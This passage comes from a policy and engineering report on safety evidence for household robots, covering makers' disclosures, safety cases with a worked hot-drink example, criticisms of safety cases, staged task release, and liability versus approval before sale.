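| Hazard log | General description of safeguards | – | – | – |
| Body declaration | Names of some test robots | Test robots, control rates and delays | Weight, speeds and materials | Weight and walking speed |
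| Policy and training-data record | One sentence on the kinds of data, and an outline of filtering | Base models, model sizes, kinds of data and labels | General account of data sources | Name of its human-behaviour dataset |
| Abstention and failure-detection report | Benchmark for refusals and requests for help; accuracy at judging progress | – | – | – |
| Home-trial report | – | Trials of π0.5 in three unfamiliar homes | – | 56% success in 30 unfamiliar homes |
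| Force, fall and stop test records | Tracks collision rates but gives no figures in its model card | – | – | – |
| Remote-operation and data record | – | – | Outline of sessions and promised privacy controls | – |
| Change record | Version name and month of latest update | A new paper for each main model | Promise of regular updates | Version name |
| Event log on the robot | – | – | – | – |

Google DeepMind is the clearest about limits. The card for its on-device policy explicitly excludes the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control, so anyone who used the policy in a walking robot would have to assess those risks. The test results are less informative. In a graph, success on a robot called SO101 rises from 6.7% to 53.3% with more hours of data per task, but Google DeepMind doesn't give the number of trials. Both percentages are consistent with 15 trials, in which case the true success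 rate with the most data could be anywhere from 30% to 75%.

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that the company's planner can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone gets too close. She also introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when unsure. An abstention report should cover all these abilities. But the planner's terms rule out safety-critical work, so a maker shouldn't use the planner's stop in place of a protective function.

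According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planner picked the correct level of task progress, out of five, 57.4% of the time. That is better than the competing models and the 20% expected from guessing, but too inaccurate to be the only way to detect that a chore is going wrong.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice may cover holes in the others. Layering safeguards is a sensible design principle, but only a hazard log for a particular robot can show which safeguard should prevent which accident.

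Figure has the broadest test in unfamiliar homes. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the robots tidied living rooms, made beds, and folded and put away towels in homes that were all in the San Francisco Bay Area. Figure used a fixed version of the system for each task. If that means three different versions, the 56% is an average over three models, and a buyer would need to know which one the robot runs.

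A model without the human-behaviour data succeeded in only 9% of trials. Market Business News notes that Figure kept the other training conditions the same, so this is good evidence that the data helped. Neither account gives the number of trials or harmful events.

1X's documents deal mainly with sales. 1X limits NEO to personal, domestic use, which seems to rule out a care home but doesn't specify whether NEO may carry a hot pan in a family's home. Smartmania.cz reports an initial block on cooking, which is closer to a real permitted-use limit.

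None of the four appears to publish results from force, fall or stop tests, even though these would be easy to understand and would reveal little about how the policy works.

### Would disclosure expose trade secrets?

Makers have good reasons to keep some of these documents and records private. They spend heavily on training data and prompts, and competitors could learn from both. A public list of weak safeguards could also help an intruder. Ando acknowledges that the most valuable records, such as those showing why a robot stopped and who intervened, are often personal, commercially sensitive or relevant to security.

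These are reasons to limit publication, but they don't justify keeping the file from inspectors. An inspector can read the whole file under a confidentiality agreement, while the public gets a summary. The summary should include:

- the permitted uses and software version
- the number of homes and trials
- harmful events, grouped by severity
- peak forces compared with the limits
- how long the maker keeps recordings
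- what nobody has tested

A competitor couldn't build a policy from this information. Physical Intelligence already publishes more sensitive details, including the models π0.7 started from.

A bigger weakness of confidential inspection is that the public has to trust an inspector whom the maker usually pays. The summary should therefore name the inspector and list any unresolved objections. The maker could also publish a hash of the complete file on the day of release. After an accident, a court could use the hash to check whether the maker had altered the file, but not to find what the maker had originally left out.

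Ando suggests using methods such as federated learning and differential privacy for logs from many homes. These let companies learn from combined data while protecting individual records. They should work well for common problems, such as a gripper that often drops wet cups, but are less useful for a single strange accident because investigators need the details these methods conceal.

### Can small makers afford it?

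Suppose, for illustration, that the complete file costs $500,000. A company that sells 10,000 robots would pay $50 per robot, while one that sells 200 would pay $2,500, more than the $1,688 price of a Nori A3. Requiring the same file from every company could leave the market to a few large ones. Ando shares this concern and proposes cheap simulation tools that the whole field could use. He warns that the tools would still cost money to set up, would need some real data for calibration and couldn't replace evidence from real-world use.

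The amount of evidence in the file should depend on the worst injury that the permitted tasks could cause. A small wheeled robot with weak arms that only folds towels might need a two-page hazard log, a body declaration, a short set of force and stop tests, and trials in a few homes. A robot that handles knives or medicines should need all ten artifacts in full, with independent tests. A start-up could begin with low-risk chores and pay for more evidence as it adds riskier ones.

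How badly a robot can hurt someone depends on its body as well as its chores. A 30-kilogram humanoid that only folds towels can still fall on a child, so its maker can't skip the fall tests. The requirements shouldn't depend on the company's size, because a start-up's robot can scald someone as badly as a large company's can.

Even the maker of the Nori A3, a robot that owners customise themselves, can measure how hard the arms push at full power, set a force limit that the owner's software can't override, and tell buyers which uses it hasn't tested. The measurements would require a force gauge and a few days of work.

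## Building the safety case and releasing tasks in stages

A robot's maker has to explain why its records of force readings, home trials and software versions are enough to show that the robot is safe to carry tea. Engineers call this explanation, together with its evidence, a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters including the Windscale nuclear reactor fire (1957), the Flixborough factory explosion (1974) and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire (1988). The rail, aviation, car and medical industries now use safety cases too.

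### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the robot stops before it touches anyone in its path". The evidence might be 300 stop tests. The argument is the reason the tests support the claim. For example, the testers may have used the heaviest load and the most slippery floor that the maker permits, so the robot's stopping distance at home should be no longer than in the tests. The argument also rests on assumptions, such as how fast the brakes wear.

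A defeater is a doubt that could make the argument fail. Some defeaters contradict the claim itself, such as a log showing that a robot rolled into someone's foot. Others break the link between the evidence and the claim. If the tested robots had better brakes than the ones on sale, the claim may still be true, but the tests no longer support it.

Companies often record such doubts badly or not at all. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, drew 16 criteria from 46 papers and turned them into a standard form. The form records who raised the doubt, which software version and component it concerns, how serious it is, what the company did about it, what risk remains and what should prompt another review. They have tried the form on two example systems but haven't yet studied whether it helps reviewers.

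Hawkins also recommends keeping three kinds of argument apart. The risk argument covers only what could directly cause or prevent harm. The confidence argument explains why the evidence is trustworthy, for instance because the testers were competent. The operational argument covers what must happen while the system is in use, such as regular sensor checks. When companies mix the three, readers struggle to find the reasons the system is safe.

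### What carries over from self-driving cars

Much of the experience with safety cases for learned systems comes from cars. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, covers products that operate without human supervision. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case and lists many topics that developers must consider, using road vehicles as its example. The third edition added trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). Many of the topics apply to other machines, but the maker of a household robot would have to add topics such as allergies and hot drinks.

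UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark or an acceptable level of risk, according to UL Standards & Engagement, so a company could write a clear, complete safety case for a robot that is still too dangerous. The first edition also gives no guidance on human supervision, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. A maker that relies on remote operators therefore needs separate evidence that those operators can prevent harm.

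The standard's most useful idea for homes is the safety performance indicator, a measurement taken during use that shows whether the robot is behaving safely and whether the assumptions in its safety case still hold.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the learned component in more detail. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument. In its driving example, the car must locate pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. To make this testable on the model, the developers require that the box it draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

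A household robot's person detector could go through the same steps. A generalist policy is much harder to assure, because nobody can specify the correct motor commands for "don't scald anyone" as they can specify the correct box around a person. AMLAS also takes the acceptable risk as given and focuses on models that learn from a fixed set of examples. That roughly describes a policy trained only on demonstrations, but not one that also learns by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to trial-and-error learning, with a delivery vehicle as its example, but leaves the trial on a physical robot for later. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, York's guidance for whole systems, SACE, has eight stages and sits above AMLAS.

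The safety-case work closest to household robots concerns cars that take spoken or written instructions. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) wrote two reusable arguments, one that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one that it accepts safe ones. They analysed nine driving situations, such as reversing and changing lanes, because the same instruction can be safe in one and dangerous in another. Household robots need both arguments too, because with only the first, a maker could claim that a robot that refuses everything is safe. Yu and colleagues applied their arguments only to SimLingo, a driving system in a simulator, so they have shown how to structure a safety case but not that it makes a real machine safer.

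### A safety case for carrying a hot drink

Suppose a wheeled robot carries open mugs 8 centimetres wide at 0.6 metres a second. It is permitted to carry a mug only if the drink is at least 2 centimetres below the rim. The maker's main claim is that, within this permitted use, the robot scalds someone on fewer than one trip in a million. The maker has to choose and defend that number, since neither UL 4600 nor AMLAS supplies one.

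| Part of the argument | Supporting claim | Artifact | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the load | The robot treats every drink as hot and refuses mugs that are too full | Abstention report with mugs filled to different levels | The camera can see the surface of the drink |
| Noticing people | A scanner separate from the policy detects adults, crawling children and pets | Body declaration showing range and blind spots | People come into view far enough away |
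| Keeping a stop available | The robot can stop within 0.35 seconds and 12 centimetres | Force, fall and stop test records | The floor grips as well as in the tests |
| Limiting a spill | A normal stop spills nothing | Permitted-use statement listing the mugs and fill levels tested | The drink stays 2 centimetres below the rim |
| Surviving a failed task | The robot leaves the mug somewhere stable, out of a child's reach | Home-trial report with every abandoned delivery | It can find a clear surface |

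The stopping figures allow 0.05 seconds for the scanner to react and braking at 2 metres per second squared. Sudden braking makes the surface of a drink swing roughly twice as far as steady braking would, so the highest deceleration without a spill is about

a = g × f / w

where g is gravitational acceleration, f is the space below the rim and w is the mug's width. With 2 centimetres of space, the limit is 2.45 metres per second squared, so the normal stop is just gentle enough.

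Suppose someone fills the mug to half a centimetre below the rim and the camera misreads the level. A wrist sensor is unlikely to catch the error, because the extra drink weighs only about 75 grams and mugs differ by more than that. The limit falls to 0.61 metres per second squared, so the normal stop spills hot tea. Braking gently enough to avoid this would take about a second and 32 centimetres. The original stop tests are still accurate, but they no longer apply to this mug, so the mistake about the load also invalidates the claims about stopping and spilling.

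The argument also fails, for a different reason, when a child runs towards the robot. An adult walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 56 centimetres while the robot stops, so the scanner has to detect them at least 68 centimetres away. A child running at 3 metres a second covers just over a metre, which raises the detection distance to about 1.2 metres. If the child comes round a door 80 centimetres from the robot, they collide before the robot stops.

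Stopping sooner wouldn't fully solve this, since the child could also run into a stationary robot and knock the mug over. All five supporting claims could be true and the child would still get burned, because the argument has no claim about what happens when someone hits the robot. The simplest remedy is to permit only mugs with lids that stay closed when they tip over, and to test those lids. Hawkins wants safety cases to influence the design in this way, not just document it.

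An inspector should also check how each safety requirement becomes an action. Tsai and colleagues distinguish the task, the intended protection, the rule that represents it in the robot, the supporting evidence, the permitted action and the physical outcome. A robot may have a rule that covers people but omits the dog, or it may approve a movement using two-second-old evidence that the hallway was empty. Tsai and colleagues also warn against treating spilled water in a test as direct evidence of injury. To estimate scalds, the maker would need a burn specialist to judge what the same amount of hot tea would do to an infant's skin.

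The maker shouldn't combine the five parts into a single confidence score. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that such calculations give trustworthy results. The parts also depend on each other, as the overfilled mug shows, so multiplying their failure rates would make the robot look safer than it is.

### Criticisms of safety cases

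The most famous failure of a safety case involved a British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish." He found that it had missed the key dangers and that a properly prepared case would have prevented the loss.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), she warns of confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to keep out. According to Hawkins, Leveson also objects that companies may write the case after it is too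 late to change the design, and that it can become mere paperwork.

The danger is particularly great for household robots because the maker also chooses most of the evidence. It could describe 30 successful deliveries in tidy flats and leave out the home with a toddler. A regulator can correct such omissions only if it reads the case, and *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists a related criticism, that the value of safety cases depends on the regulatory culture around them.

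Leveson argued on an engineers' mailing list in 2014 that a prescribed process avoids this bias because the company doesn't select what the regulator sees. This is a good reason to make some tests compulsory, such as stop tests with a full cup. But nobody has a complete list of tests for a policy that accepts any sentence as an instruction. A robot could pass every prescribed test and still drag a pitcher off the table with a lamp cord. Household robots therefore need both fixed tests and an argument about the hazards those tests leave out.

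Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases. They reject the claim that companies write them only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hawkins's method requires the writers to look for challenges after each step of the argument, submit the case for independent review and update it when the system or its use changes. He illustrates the method with a simplified insulin pump, which shows how the steps work but doesn't show that they reduce bias.

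Independent review is the most important of these remedies, provided that the reviewers can run their own tests. If they see only the maker's results, the maker's choice of what to include may skew their judgment. The maker should also set its tests and pass limits before running them, and record the doubts it rejected and why. Indicators from real homes help because they can show that the safety case is wrong after everyone has agreed to it. If the case assumes that people come within half a metre of the robot on 5% of trips and the logs show 12%, the maker has to revise the case even if nobody has been hurt.

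### Unlocking tasks by the harm they can cause

A maker can limit the damage from mistakes in its safety case by releasing tasks gradually. Ando suggests testing robots in stages: setup, a realistic but limited environment, a pilot at one site, a move to other sites, software updates and degraded conditions. Checks then continue after these stages. He leaves each field to set its own thresholds. The groups and numbers below are illustrative and assume a slow, light robot on wheels, because a heavy humanoid can cause serious injury even while folding towels.

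| Tasks | Worst likely harm | Condition for unlocking |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels, tidying soft toys | Bruise or pinched finger | Physical tests passed, then 3,000 supervised tasks in 50 homes without injury |
| Cold drinks, plastic dishes | Minor cut or a slip on a wet floor | 300 staged encounters with a dummy without harmful contact |
| Hot drinks with lids, glassware | Scald or deep cut | 90,000 cold-drink trips in 1,000 homes without a spill on anyone, plus independent review |
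| Cooking, medicines, sharp knives | Death or permanent injury | A separate safety case and independent approval for each task |

Success with one group of tasks supports only part of the safety case for the next. Folding 10,000 towels can show that a robot notices people and stops for them, but not that it can carry hot tea without spilling it. Carrying cold drinks is a better test because the robot can handle them the same way, and a spill would wet someone rather than burn them.

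If 1,000 robots each carry three cold drinks a day for 30 days, they make 90,000 trips. With a correlation of 0.01 between trips in the same home, these provide about as much evidence as 48,000 independent trips. If no drink spills on anyone, the maker can be 95% confident that this happens on fewer than one trip in 16,000. To support its target of one scald in a million trips, it would also have to show that fewer than about one in 60 of those spills would burn someone if the drink were hot. A good lid and a temperature limit might achieve that, but the maker would have to test them.

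Remote supervision reduces risk less than one might expect because operators respond with a delay. If connection delay and the operator's reaction time total 1.2 seconds, a robot moving at 0.6 metres per second travels 72 centimetres before the operator can intervene. An operator has time to postpone a delivery because children are playing in the hallway, but can't react fast enough to reliably catch a falling mug.

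The maker should decide in advance what would make it withdraw a task:

- If someone needs medical treatment, every robot stops doing that task until an independent reviewer accepts the explanation.
- If near misses in a week reach a fixed number, the maker suspends the task. Suppose it expects two a week and suspends the task at seven. It has an 87% chance of noticing within a week if the rate rises fivefold, and about a 21% chance of one or more false alarms a year.
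- If an indicator shows that an assumption in the safety case is false, the affected tasks go back to supervised use.
- If an update changes the policy or its prompt, the maker repeats the relevant hazard tests before the robot does the task alone.

These rules depend on good incident reports. Many families won't report a small spill, so the robot should log drops, contacts and sudden stops automatically and let people add what its sensors missed. The maker also has to report the number of trips, because 12 spills in a thousand trips are far more worrying than 12 in a million. In 2021 the American road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Makers of home robots have general duties to report serious hazards, but there appears to be no similar scheme for comparing their incidents and near misses.

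### What 1X has held back

1X's plan for NEO has some elements of staged release. SMARTmania reports that the robot will initially be blocked from cooking and that employees' homes will get priority. These measures limit the possible harm and the number of people exposed.

1X doesn't appear to have published what NEO must achieve before it may cook, or what would make the company block a task again. It is also unclear whether the block applies when an owner or operator controls the robot. A ban on cooking also doesn't cover every hot liquid. In 1X's videos, NEO takes a mug from someone and carries it to the kitchen. Børnich has said that the robot can't pick up hot things, which suggests that hot tea is off limits, but an inspector would need to know how NEO recognises a mug that is still half full of hot tea.

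### How much proof should come before sale?

Some makers argue that robots can become safe and useful only by learning in real homes. Børnich's "social contract" with early buyers rests on this idea. The best argument for this view is that no laboratory can reproduce the variety of real households. Black and colleagues' experiments support this argument, since π0.5 generally performed better as they trained it in more locations.

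That is good evidence for collecting data in homes, but not for letting customers' robots attempt dangerous tasks. Developers can collect data in employees' homes, record people doing chores, or give the robot harmless versions of a task. Sinha and colleagues point out that recording dangerous situations can endanger people, and they reject the idea that developers can build a capable robot first and make it safe later.

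Supporters of independent approval before sale can point out that families have no practical way to assess a policy, and that children and visitors never agreed to the risk. Simple tests can also reveal serious faults early. When Jang, Choi and colleagues gave six policies an empty instruction, none could hold still. But approval works best when there is an agreed test, and nobody has one for most of a generalist policy's decisions. Frequent updates would also force an approval body to either delay improvements or approve versions it has barely examined.

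A third approach lets makers sell their robots and relies on liability and insurance. The maker usually knows more about its robot than a regulator does, and making it pay for injuries gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Insurers could charge less for robots with good logs and safe records, and could adjust their prices faster than a committee can revise a standard. There is little evidence yet that this works for household robots, because insurers have hardly any injury data.

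Liability may also give makers little incentive to prevent rare injuries. Suppose one robot in 10,000 causes a severe burn each year, and each burn costs the maker $200,000. The expected cost is $20 per robot per year, compared with nearly $6,000 in annual subscription fees for a NEO. Compensation can't undo a child's burns, and a bankrupt start-up may not pay it.

These approaches suit different tasks. For towels and soft toys, a maker's own tests, public incident figures and insurance are probably enough, and learning in homes exposes people to little danger. For hot drinks, an independent reviewer should examine the safety case before the maker unlocks the task, even though no review can prove that scalds will be extremely rare. Cooking and medicines justify formal approval, and makers should keep them blocked until adequate tests exist.
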